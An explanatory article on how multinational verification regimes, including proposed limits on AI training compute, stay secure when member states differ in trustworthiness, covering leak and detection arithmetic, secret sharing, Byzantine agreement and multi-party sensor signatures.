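# Security of multinational verification regimes when participants differ in trustworthiness

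## What a multinational verification regime does, and what it means to trust a member

When states agree to limit something dangerous, such as nuclear missiles or nerve gas, they usually also agree on how to check that everyone keeps to the limit. The rules, institutions and equipment used for checking are called a verification regime. Some regimes have two members. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. Other regimes have well over a hundred members, which check each other jointly even though some trust each other very little. A natural worry is that such a regime can be only as strong as its least trusted member.

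Researchers have proposed similar regimes for artificial intelligence. In an invented example, five states agree that none will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation unless it declares the training run in advance and lets the others monitor it. (Training is the long computation that produces a model from data.) Four of the states expect each other to keep the agreement, but they suspect that the fifth, state E, will either train a large model in secret or pass what it learns about the others' data centres to its own laboratories. If E joins, its engineers will help to vet the sensors, its nationals may serve as inspectors and its government will vote on disputed cases. Leaving E out is hardly safer. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, a UN research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, points out that a regime has no legal power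 to check a state that never joined.

The rule in this example comes from War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, which imagines it between the United States and China alone. *Proving the Negative* adds that a real regime would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. As of early December 2026, no AI treaty with monitoring of this kind is in force. The first binding AI treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026).

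### Why the limit is on computing power

A trained model, its training data and its program code are all files, so anyone who holds them can copy them and hide the copies. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that specialised AI chips are easier to put under verifiable control than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, needs enormous amounts of computation, and that the machines supplying it fill large, visible data centres. It also argues that a government can withhold chips from a buyer, which it cannot do with an algorithm that is already public.

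Chips can also be counted, and the count limits how much computation their owner can do with them. For example, if each chip performs at most 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. If the agreed limit is higher than that, the owner cannot break it with those chips in 100 days, whatever software they run, but a lower limit requires someone to check what the chips are doing.

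Counting advanced AI chips is feasible because so few firms make them. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that these chips use, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore register nearly every new chip before it reached a customer.

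Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the rest belongs to smaller known firms or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Finding a chip also doesn't reveal what it computes. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that a few years of serious work could change that.

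### From declaration to response

UNIDIR and VERTIC define verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) places a declaration before this work and enforcement after it. This gives five stages: declaration, monitoring, analysis, finding and response. Different people act at each stage, so a dishonest member's opportunities differ from one stage to the next.

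The inspected party makes the declaration. In the five-state case, E's government would ask its companies how many chips they own, where the chips are and which large training runs they plan, and would send the answers to the other members. All five states do this, so each is both an inspected and an inspecting party (computer scientists call these roles "Prover" and "Verifier"). The inspecting parties then have to confirm that the declared activity is what E claims it is, and satisfy themselves that E has no undeclared activity.

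Monitoring is the collection of information for these purposes. A state can do some of it alone and without permission, using satellites and intelligence services. The rest needs E's cooperation because it relies on power meters inside a data centre, devices that record traffic between chips, and visits by inspectors. The meters and recording devices are on E's territory and use E's electricity, so the party under suspicion hosts the equipment.

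Members differ greatly in their ability to interpret the readings. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that even the United States, with the most advanced monitoring technology of any country, struggled to use all of its data in good time. A small state with few analysts will usually have to accept the interpretation of another state or an international secretariat.

A finding is the formal judgement that a party has or has not kept the agreement. It requires interpretation as well as measurement, because the judges must separate clerical errors from deliberate violations and real suspicions from politically convenient ones. In large treaties, a committee of member states makes the findings. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an Executive Council, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, has a Board of Governors. E might hold a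 seat on such a committee.

Governments are responsible for responding to a violation. Baker and colleagues cite the IAEA, which verifies compliance itself but refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. E can also refuse to be checked, and a well-drafted agreement makes that refusal itself a violation.

### Two parties, many parties and outside monitors

A bilateral regime has two parties and a multilateral regime has more. A third-party monitor is a state or body that checks compliance on the parties' behalf and belongs to neither side of a dispute. The number of parties does not determine who does the checking. Five states could inspect each other directly, use an international agency, or combine the two, as many states do when they monitor with their own satellites while an agency inspects.

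Bilateral regimes settle accusations in private meetings between the two governments. If they cannot agree, the accuser has no one to appeal to within the treaty. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that it can then only take measures of its own, up to withdrawal. In a regime with five members, E's ability to stop an inspection depends heavily on the voting rule. E can block it alone if every member must consent, but needs allies if a majority is enough. Members can avoid relying on each other's inspectors if they agree on an outside agency. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers checks built into the computing hardware particularly attractive when there is no third party that everyone trusts.

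In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues conclude that multilateral settings produce weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features of their verification provisions, including how deep inspectors may go and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the INF Treaty (53.7). The multilateral Biological Weapons Convention, which never acquired a verification protocol, scored 18.8.

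The scores measure what the treaties provide for, under weights that the researchers chose, not how many violations anyone caught. Still, the ranking does not fit well with the simplest version of the weakest-link worry. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little, yet they negotiated the most thorough checks on the list. Wan and colleagues attribute this to symmetry, since both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand rigour. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which ranked fourth with 48.8, fits a related explanation, because it had several participants but placed its nuclear limits on Iran alone. Large memberships may weaken verification mostly because many governments with unequal means have to accept the same text, rather than because one of them is likely to cheat.

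### Four protections and five ways to fail

A working regime gives its members four protections. Detection is its ability to notice a violation. Integrity of evidence is the assurance that nobody forged, altered or selectively withheld the data. Confidentiality is the assurance that checking reveals only whether a member is complying, so that inspectors who confirm the size of a training run do not also learn the model's design. Continuity is the regime's ability to keep working when a member obstructs it or leaves.

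None of these has to be perfect. UNIDIR and VERTIC propose that detection is adequate if it gives a reasonable chance of discovering a militarily significant violation in time to act on it. Continuity may deserve more attention in AI than it got in older treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that signatories will want a plausible way out, because their assessment of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in other fields. The designers of an AI regime should probably plan for a member's withdrawal.

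"Untrustworthy" can mean at least five things about a member, and they do not threaten the same protections.

| How the member fails | What it might look like in state E | Protection most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks the rule | E trains a model above the limit in an undeclared data centre | Detection |
| It forges or withholds evidence | E feeds false readings to a power meter, or deletes a week of logs | Integrity of evidence |
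| It leaks secrets | An inspector from E passes a rival's methods to E's laboratories | Confidentiality |
| It obstructs decisions | E votes down inspections, delays visas or threatens to leave | Continuity |
| It is honest but poorly secured | Outsiders break into E's ministry and copy the inspection files, or tamper with sensors that E hosts | Confidentiality and integrity of evidence |

Breaking the rule differs from the other failures in the table because it leaves the verification system intact. A state that trains a forbidden model and does nothing else still faces the checks that the other members built to catch it. The other failures damage the system itself. In practice, a serious cheat would combine them, forging evidence to hide the forbidden training run and obstructing the inspection that might expose the forgery. But a state can also damage the system without wanting to break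 the rule. For example, a government might keep to the training limit and still steal its neighbours' commercial secrets.

Poor security is the easiest failure to overlook, because the usual reasons for trusting a government, such as its record and interests, have little to do with how well it guards a server room. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that smugglers could divert chips, or someone could manipulate them, before they reach a secure enclosure, and calls for stronger protection of supply chains and data centres. Someone other than the host state could be responsible for the diversion or manipulation.

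### Trust depends on who is judging, and for what task

The question "how far can we trust E?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is trusting E, and to do what. Suppose state A has the largest AI industry and the best satellites of the five, while state C is small, neutral and careless about computer security. A's officials worry that E will cheat, and E's officials believe A's inspectors are spies. Both states might accept C's nationals as inspectors but refuse to store confidential files on C's computers. Asked for the least trusted participant, A would name E, E would name A, and a security engineer would name C, and all three could be right.

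Some existing treaties already allow for differences in trust by letting a party strike individual inspectors, or all inspectors of a given nationality, from the list of people who may visit it, according to a handbook from UNIDIR and VERTIC. According to the handbook, how much checking is enough also depends on the relationship between the parties. Enemies may treat a small or accidental violation as dangerous, while states on good terms accept looser checks. Most treaties nevertheless apply the same checks to every party with the same obligations, whatever anyone thinks of its intentions. The IAEA, for example, spends heavily on inspecting states that almost nobody suspects, but this spares its members from having to agree on which states to suspect.

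Technical evidence also has to be judged by someone. An attestation is a digitally signed statement that a chip produces about its own identity, software or activity, and *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that it is only as useful as the authority that verifies it. If A recognises the body that vouches for the signing keys and E does not, the signature counts as evidence only for A.

### Two forms of the weakest-link claim

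The strong form of the weakest-link claim is that any one bad member defeats the regime. The weak form is that each bad member lowers some protection, perhaps only a little. People who repeat the saying often confuse the two, but they lead to very different decisions about state E. If the strong form is true, the other four states should exclude E or abandon the project. If only the weak form is true, they can admit E and spend more on whichever protection it threatens.

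Baker and colleagues come close to the strong form when they write that a verification regime is "only as robust as its weakest completion of a subgoal". Their subgoals, however, are tasks, such as verifying that known data centres do only what their owners have declared, or that nobody has a hidden one. A violator who wants to avoid capture will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, so excellent monitoring of declared sites is of little use if hidden sites are easy to build. (They note an exception for a violator who spreads small violations over several routes.) The weakest-link reasoning extends to members only if some task depends on one member alone, for instance if E's own inspectors are the only people who ever visit E's data centres.

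Baker and colleagues want several independent methods for each task, so that defeating one leaves others in place. The same principle can be applied to people and states. The useful measure is then the collusion threshold, the smallest number of participants who must act dishonestly together to defeat a given protection. Under the strong form, this number is always one. It could well be one for a secret that all five states hold, since any of them can reveal it, and higher for a sensor reading that three states record separately. How much each additional honest check improves the odds is a question of probability.

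## How many dishonest members it takes: the arithmetic of the weakest-link claim

Suppose that the five states each keep a copy of the same confidential file, such as a list of the places where they have installed sensors. In any year each state has some chance of leaking it, through a spy, a careless official or a break-in. The file stays secret only if all five keep it secret. If the leaks are independent, so that a leak by one state makes a leak by another neither more nor less likely, the chance that nobody leaks is the product of the individual chances. For n members with leak risks p₁ to pₙ:

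chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In this invented example, the yearly risk of a leak is 1% each for states A and B, 2% for D, 5% for C, whose computer security is poor, and 20% for E. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 73%, so the chance of a leak is 27%. Without E, it is 8.8%.

For this kind of secret, the weakest-link saying is too optimistic. The group leaks more often than its leakiest member, because the other four add their own risks. Excluding E helps a lot, but at the same yearly rates the other four would still have a 60% chance of at least one leak over ten years, compared with 96% for all five. A large group can be as risky as a small one with a bad member. If a hundred states each had a yearly risk of only 1%, the chance of at least one leak would be 63% every year. The other states could also keep E and help it secure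 its computers. If that halved E's yearly risk to 10%, the group's yearly chance of a leak would fall from 27% to 18%.

### Splitting the secret

A secret can be split among members instead of copied in full to each one. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide it into n shares so that any k of them can reconstruct it, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. For k = 2, the secret can be represented as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each member receives a different point on the line. Two points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one member alone learns nothing. For larger k, the scheme uses a curve that takes k points to determine.

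In the five-state example with k = 2, the chance that no share leaks in a year is 73.0% and the chance that exactly one leaks is 25.1%. The chance that an outsider gets the two shares needed is therefore 1.9%. With k = 3, when three shares are needed, it is about 0.05%.

A higher k makes it easier to block access to the file. If any k of n members can open it, n − k + 1 members can keep it shut by refusing to take part. With k = 5, E could do this alone. Shamir described the method as suited to "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" and warned that giving each member a veto can paralyse the group. He recommended setting n = 2k − 1 for robust storage. For five states that means k = 3, so three of them must act together either to open the file or to block it.

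Shares also need replacing, because a thief could otherwise combine a share stolen in the second year with another stolen in the ninth. Over ten years, the risk with k = 2 is about 55% if the members keep the same shares throughout, and about 18% if they receive fresh shares every year and the old ones become useless. Shamir pointed out that new shares can be issued without changing the secret.

Members can hold unequal numbers of shares to reflect unequal trust. Suppose A, B, C and D hold two shares each, E holds one, and opening the file takes four. Any two of A, B, C and D can open it, but E and one partner cannot. The yearly risk drops to 0.24%, the same as it would be without E, because E's share never affects whether a group can open the file. E's negotiators would presumably notice this.

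Splitting a secret protects it only while it is stored. Once two states have combined their shares and read the file, both know what is in it. Shamir's example avoids this with a cheque-signing machine that rebuilds the signing key from three executives' cards, signs the cheque, and then destroys the key. A dishonest executive therefore needs two accomplices to forge a cheque.

### One honest detector can be enough

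Detection works the other way round. A violation escapes only if every state that is looking for it misses it. If member i has a chance dᵢ of noticing the violation and reporting it, and these chances are independent:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

Suppose E is the violator, and each member's chance of detecting and reporting the violation is an invented figure of 50% for A, which has the best satellites, 40% for B, 30% for D, 20% for C and 0% for E, which won't report itself. The chance that all five miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 1, or 17%, so the chance of detection is 83%, compared with 50% for A alone. Including E does not reduce the chance of detection, because it only multiplies the chance of a miss by 1. To be sure of escaping, E would have to corrupt or deceive all four other members.

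E can still weaken detection here if it learns the others' methods. Suppose E learns from joint planning where they are looking, and finds a hiding place that halves each state's chance of detection. The combined chance then falls from 83% to 54%.

If one report is enough for a formal finding, any member can have a rival found in violation by making up a report. Requiring reports from at least two states prevents a member from doing this alone, but real violations then also need two witnesses, and detection drops to 44%.

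| Invented example | All five states | Without E |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of a file that every state holds | 27% a year | 8.8% a year |
| Leak of a file that takes any two shares to read | 1.9% a year | 0.24% a year |
| Detection when one report is enough | 83% | 83% |
| Detection when two states must report | 44% | 44% |

Inspectors can rarely check everything, so they often check a random sample. If a share p of the records is false, and an inspector who looks at a false record always recognises it, the chance that k random checks find at least one is:

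1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the records are false, 100 checks find a false one 63% of the time, and 300 checks find one 95% of the time. This holds whether there are 100,000 records or a billion, which makes sampling practical. The size of the violation matters much more. If only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 checks find one just 26% of the time. For this reason, Baker and colleagues warn that sampling may not reliably distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

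The formula fails if E knows the sample in advance, because it can then put only those records in order. For checks on the everyday use of AI models, Harack and colleagues suggest that the inspected party first commit cryptographically to its records, so that any later change can be detected. The inspecting party would choose which records to examine only after that. Any list of chosen records must stay secret until E has committed, and a single leak can defeat the check.

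### How much effort members will make

These formulas take each member's care and skill as given, but governments decide how much to spend on both. Economists have studied this as a problem of public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of people's contributions. It equals the smallest contribution under a weakest-link rule, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link, and the largest under a best-shot rule, as when one success is enough for everybody.

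Hirshleifer found that groups come closer to the ideal amount of effort under the weakest-link rule than under ordinary summation, and fall further short under the best-shot rule. A member who slacks in a weakest-link group immediately damages its own protection, while a member of a best-shot group can leave the work to somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this on human subjects in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

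Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same rules to computer security. In its model, each member weighs the value of a working system against the cost of its own effort. When only the total effort counts, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. Independent detection fits this case because taking logarithms turns the product of the miss chances into a sum, to which each state contributes. Even with no dishonest member, if A cared most and B, C and D stopped looking, detection would fall from 83% to A's own 50% unless A worked harder to make up for them.

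When security depends on the lowest effort any member makes, the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone, because spending more than that achieves nothing. An eager member cannot get the others to match it by contributing more. In Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, each party has a maximum that it will contribute, however much more the other gives. A file that every state holds comes close to this case when one state is much more likely to lose it than the rest. State A has less reason to spend heavily on guarding the file if State E will probably lose it anyway.

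Varian also found that when some members find effort harder than others do, adding members raises reliability if it depends on total effort and lowers it if it depends on the minimum effort. A larger group is likely to include both a more willing member and a more reluctant one. If all members are identical, adding more makes no difference in the weakest-link case, so the decline comes from the differences between members and not from their number.

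Varian's remedy for weakest-link systems is a standard of due care, under which a member pays for a failure only if its own effort was below the standard. The equivalent for the five states would be a minimum level of computer security that each must meet before it receives any files. This would work on a lazy member but do much less to stop a government that wants the regime to fail. Varian models that situation separately, as a contest whose outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's.

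### Agreeing on what happened

Members who collect evidence separately also have to agree on its contents. Suppose a sensor in one of E's data centres sends its reading to A and C, and E can alter the messages on the way. A receives "compliant" and C receives "violation". When they compare readings, A cannot tell whether E altered a message or C is lying about what it received, and C has the same doubt about A.

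Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem, after a 1982 paper of that name by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In the paper, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

With three generals, one traitor is enough to make it impossible to guarantee that the loyal ones agree. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and did tell Lieutenant 2 to retreat, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

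A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants end up with the same three reports and so reach the same decision. In general, with n participants and f traitors, Lamport and colleagues proved that a solution exists only if

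n ≥ 3f + 1

Five states could therefore cope with one traitor but not two, which would take seven.

Signatures remove this limit, because the proof depends on a traitor's ability to misreport what somebody else said. If each message carries a signature that nobody can forge and anyone can check, Lieutenant 2 cannot invent an order from a loyal commander. If a treacherous commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants can detect it by comparing them. Lamport and colleagues showed that loyal generals can then reach agreement however many traitors there are. This is a strong reason for the five states to have sensors sign their readings at the source.

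The theorem behind n ≥ 3f + 1 is about whether the honest participants end up with the same information, which may be false. It is not a rule that a treaty needs more than two-thirds of its members to be honest. Lamport and colleagues say that a faulty input device can supply meaningless values, and that an important input should come from several separate devices. If E covers a power meter's probe, even a perfect protocol will deliver the same wrong reading to everybody.

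The theorem also assumes that loyal generals follow the procedure exactly, whereas two honest governments can look at the same satellite image and disagree. It further assumes that any general may be a traitor and that no one has grounds for suspecting one more than another. Cryptobern's *Asymmetric distributed trust*, a cryptography research page, calls this "trust by numbers" and describes newer protocols that let each participant choose whom to trust. Such protocols would suit states better, but they are harder to get right. The payment network Ripple adopted one of them, and several researchers later refuted the claim that it always produces agreement.

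### The weakest member and the weakest task

Baker and colleagues apply the weakest-link rule to tasks rather than to members. They list four subgoals, each of which blocks one way to cheat. The percentages in this table are invented.

| What the inspecting parties must establish | How E might cheat | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Declared computation took place as declared | E reports a harmless training run in place of the real one | 90% |
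| Declared computation has the properties that the rules require | E reports truthfully a run that breaks a rule, and hopes nobody notices | 95% |
| Declared data centres do no undeclared work | E uses known chips for a secret run | 83% |
| There are no undeclared data centres or large scattered collections of chips | E builds a hidden site | 30% |

If E wants above all to avoid detection, it will build the hidden site. The regime's chance of catching E is then 30%, the lowest figure in the table, and raising the 90% to 99% would not change it.

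When several states work on the same task, their efforts add up, so a useless state does no harm as long as others are doing the task too. But a cheat will exploit the task the regime does worst, so leaving any task to one bad member weakens the whole regime. If only E's own inspectors searched its territory for hidden sites, the 30% chance of finding them would fall to zero, and so would the regime's chance of catching E. Adding an independent searcher with a 30% chance would restore both to 30%.

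Baker and colleagues note that the cheat may have practical reasons to take a riskier route, for instance if a hidden site would cost too much, and that it may also combine small violations. Suppose E does half of a forbidden training run at a small hidden site and the other half on known chips. If the two operations have detection chances of 10% and 15%, the combined chance is about 24%, lower than for doing the whole run at one hidden site. If each has a 20% chance, the combined chance is 36%, which is higher than for the single site. Baker and colleagues therefore say that splitting a violation can raise or lower the chance of detection, depending on the individual chances and how they correlate.

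One suggested remedy is a buffer, for example setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the violation that matters. A cheat who splits a forbidden run between two routes must put at least half of it into one of them. If all four routes are open, the threshold should be a quarter by the same reasoning. A lower threshold brings more innocent users under inspection and is closer to the statistical noise.

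### When failures come together

Almost every reassuring number so far depends on independence. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting past another. If the mechanisms are fully independent, the chance of getting past both is 20% × 5%, or 1%. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 40% chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, at least one would catch it about 95% of the time.

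Reliability engineers measure the departure from independence with a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that have the same cause as failures in other components. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes using it for audits of AI agents. If half of the second mechanism's failures in Harack and colleagues' example came from something that also disables the first, the cheat would get past both at least 2.5% of the time, compared with 1% if the failures were independent.

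A shared supplier is one common cause of failure. Suppose the four honest states all buy their sensors from one manufacturer, and there is a 10% chance that E has tampered with the sensors to blind them all. Detection falls from 83% to 75%, and adding more sensors from the same manufacturer cannot raise it above 90%. Monitoring inside the chip has the same problem because few firms make advanced chips.

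Separate suppliers are not enough either. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. A later replication with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found substantial shared failures. States that delegate their analysis to AI models should expect similar overlap. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families together amounted to roughly two independent votes.

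*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai 2026) points to the theory behind such results: some inputs are hard for everyone, so people fail on the same ones however separately they work. The same is probably true of hiding places. Suppose four states each have a 50% chance of finding a randomly chosen site. If their chances were independent, all four would miss it about 6% of the time. If instead half of all sites are easy, with a 90% chance for each state, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, all four miss a randomly chosen site 33% of the time. But E will not choose at random, and if it picks a hard site, all four miss it 66% of the time.

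Rovai's own case shows how a shared definition can defeat two otherwise separate checks. His team compared two public catalogues of satellites and other objects in orbit, and calculated seven totals by two technically different routes. The routes agreed on all seven, but three of the totals were wrong. The worst error was in the count of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other did not. Both routes gave 932, but the figure after two rounds of correction was 220. Both routes relied on the same misreading of one catalogue's status codes. Rovai then asked AI models to write an independent check, and 72 of 75 attempts reproduced the wrong count. Treaty members could make the same kind of mistake if they all used the same flawed definition of a "training run".

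Shared intelligence can produce agreement on something false. Before the Iraq war of 2003, US intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme. *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that an official US inquiry found the "primary reason" for this misjudgement was reliance on one informant, code-named Curveball, whose claims the agencies had failed to scrutinise. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had stockpiles of biological weapons. The National Security Archive notes that he based this on CIA data that came mainly, and indirectly, from the same man. A government that heard the claim from several US agencies was in effect relying on one person.

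UN weapons inspectors, a separate source of information, gathered evidence shortly before the war that disproved Curveball's account, but the White House ignored it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. The case matters for any rule that requires two states to report before the regime acts. If two states each have an independent 5% chance of making a false accusation, both will do so only 0.25% of the time, but if they rely on the same informant, the figure may be close to 5%.

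Alliances raise a different problem, because allies can coordinate on purpose. In the example of the divided file, C and E together hold the two shares needed to read it. The 1.9% risk applies only if they leak separately and by chance. If they are secretly allied, they can read the file whenever they like. Designers should therefore count states that act together as one participant when setting a threshold. With a threshold of three shares, C and E would still need to win over a third state.

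## Sensor data that rivals can both believe

Sensors can give a verification regime evidence that does not depend on an informant or an ally, but the best place for a sensor is often on the territory of the state being monitored. American engineers faced this problem when they worked on limits to underground nuclear tests. A large test shakes the ground on other continents, but a small one may be hard to distinguish from natural tremors, especially if the tester muffles it by setting it off in a cavity or in porous rock. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Technology* (1989), detecting such tests would require a network of seismometers 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart, so some would have to be inside the United States and the Soviet Union. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, built a station for this purpose in the late 1970s and designed it to run unattended.

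Both governments also had to be able to believe the station's data. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, assumed that each would deceive the other if it could. After nearly two decades of work at the laboratory, he presented what he called a complete technical solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988).

### Forged readings and unread messages

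Suppose state A installs a seismometer in state E. The readings travel over cables that E controls, so A worries that E will replace the record of an explosion with the record of a quiet day. A could prevent this by having the seismometer encrypt everything with a secret key. But E would then be unable to read the data leaving its territory, and might reasonably suspect that the device was also sending military intelligence.

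*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a compromise called authentication without secrecy. The sensor adds to each reading a pattern that A expects, then encrypts the two together so that E cannot cut off the pattern and attach it to a false reading. In Simmons's example, the reading has 48 bits and the pattern is 16 zeros. A decrypts the block and accepts it only if the zeros are there. A block that E makes up without knowing the key has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

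E must also decrypt the block to check that it contains only the reading. In ordinary encryption the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, so E could forge readings as soon as it had the key. A can prevent this by handing over each key only after the message has arrived, and using a new key for the next one. But E must then let every message out unread and trust A until the key comes. Simmons noted that this risk may be unacceptable when the message is very long.

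Public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman introduced in 1976, solved the problem by using one key to lock and another to unlock. Someone who knows the unlocking key cannot work out the locking key. E can therefore have the unlocking key in advance and read every block before passing it on, but cannot forge a block that A would accept.

With a digital signature, a sensor sends its reading unencrypted, along with a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes a seismometer in which a tamper-proof module signs each block of data. The data go to both governments, and perhaps to a United Nations site.

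### Convincing an outsider

Suppose that A accuses E of a secret test and shows the signed record to the UN Security Council. E replies that A built the sensor, knows its signing key and forged the record. The Council cannot rule this out, because the signature protects only against forgery by E. A could also undermine genuine evidence by publishing the key, because anyone could then have produced the record.

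In the final scheme, each party adds its own authentication to the data. A reading from the seismometer would carry A's signature and E's, and possibly those of other states. As Simmons put it, each participant then has to trust only the part of the system that it contributed. Forging a record would take both A's key and E's, so A knows that E did not forge it, and E cannot accuse A of doing so. The Council can accept a record that incriminates E unless it thinks that E helped A forge it.

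The signing keys still have to stay secret, but none of the data does. If A publishes its key, the record still carries E's signature, which A cannot forge.

| Design | Can E forge a reading? | Can E read what leaves? | Does it convince an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain readings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Readings encrypted with A's secret key | No | No | No |
| One shared key, released after each message | No | Only afterwards | No |
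| Public-key signature by A | No | Yes | Not if A might have forged it |
| Signatures by every party | Only if all the others help | Yes | Yes, unless every party conspired |

This reverses the weakest-link claim for the integrity of evidence. An undetectable forgery requires every signer to collude, so one honest signer is enough to prevent it. Adding E to the group can't make forgery easier, however dishonest E is.

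With the invented risks in the five-state example, a file held by all five states had a 27% chance of leaking in a year. If those were instead each state's risk of losing its signing key, an outsider would have a 1 in 50 million chance of obtaining all five keys in a year. E already has its own key and needs only the other four, so its chance would be 1 in 10 million.

Both figures are based on the assumption that the keys are exposed independently of one another, which may be badly wrong. The signing modules are all in the same installation on E's territory. If they share a casing or a manufacturer, one successful break-in could expose every key. It would be safer for each state to build its own module, with its own protection against tampering.

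Multiple signatures also create a new way to obstruct verification. If a record counts only when it carries all five signatures, E can invalidate every record by breaking its own module. The members could instead agree that each state may rely on its own signature, and that a missing signature is grounds for an inspection.

### Messages inside a signature

E can read the data before they leave, but the signature itself may hide a message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel, a kind of covert channel, which passes hidden information through a link meant to carry only approved data.

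His simplest example hides one binary digit. The sensor has two secret locking keys, though E believes it has only one. Either key turns a reading into a block that E's unlocking key opens correctly, but the two blocks look different. The sensor uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. E opens the block, finds the expected reading and notices nothing wrong. A knows both keys, so it can lock the same reading with each and see which result matches the block the sensor sent.

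Some signature schemes have room for much more, because they use a random number each time they sign. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer chooses a prime number p, a base w and a secret key u. It publishes p, w and k, where k is the remainder when w^u is divided by p. To sign a reading m, it picks a random number r that has no factor in common with p − 1. It computes x, the remainder of w^r divided by p, and then finds the y that satisfies

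m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

Here "mod p − 1" means that the two sides leave the same remainder when divided by p − 1. The signature consists of x and y. Anyone can check it by confirming that k^x × x^y and w^m leave the same remainder when divided by p.

To hide a message, the sensor uses it as the value of r. If A knows u, it can solve the equation for r and recover the message. For example, if p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, then k = 17. If the reading is 21 and the hidden message is 3, then x = 10 and y = 13. E's check succeeds because both sides leave a remainder of 14 when divided by 23. A solves 21 = 7 × 10 + 13r (mod 22) and gets r = 3. Real signatures use numbers more than a hundred digits long, so E cannot work out u or distinguish the message from a random choice.

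Simmons calculated that this method lets the hidden channel carry as much information as the open one. He also hid messages in a second signature scheme, which J. M. Pollard broke within a week of Simmons's conference talk. The ElGamal version remained, and *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994) extended the idea to the US government's signature standard.

This creates a conflict between preventing forgery and preventing leaks, both of which members want. If five governments each supply a signing module, a forger needs all five keys, but any one of the modules could leak E's secrets to the government that built it.

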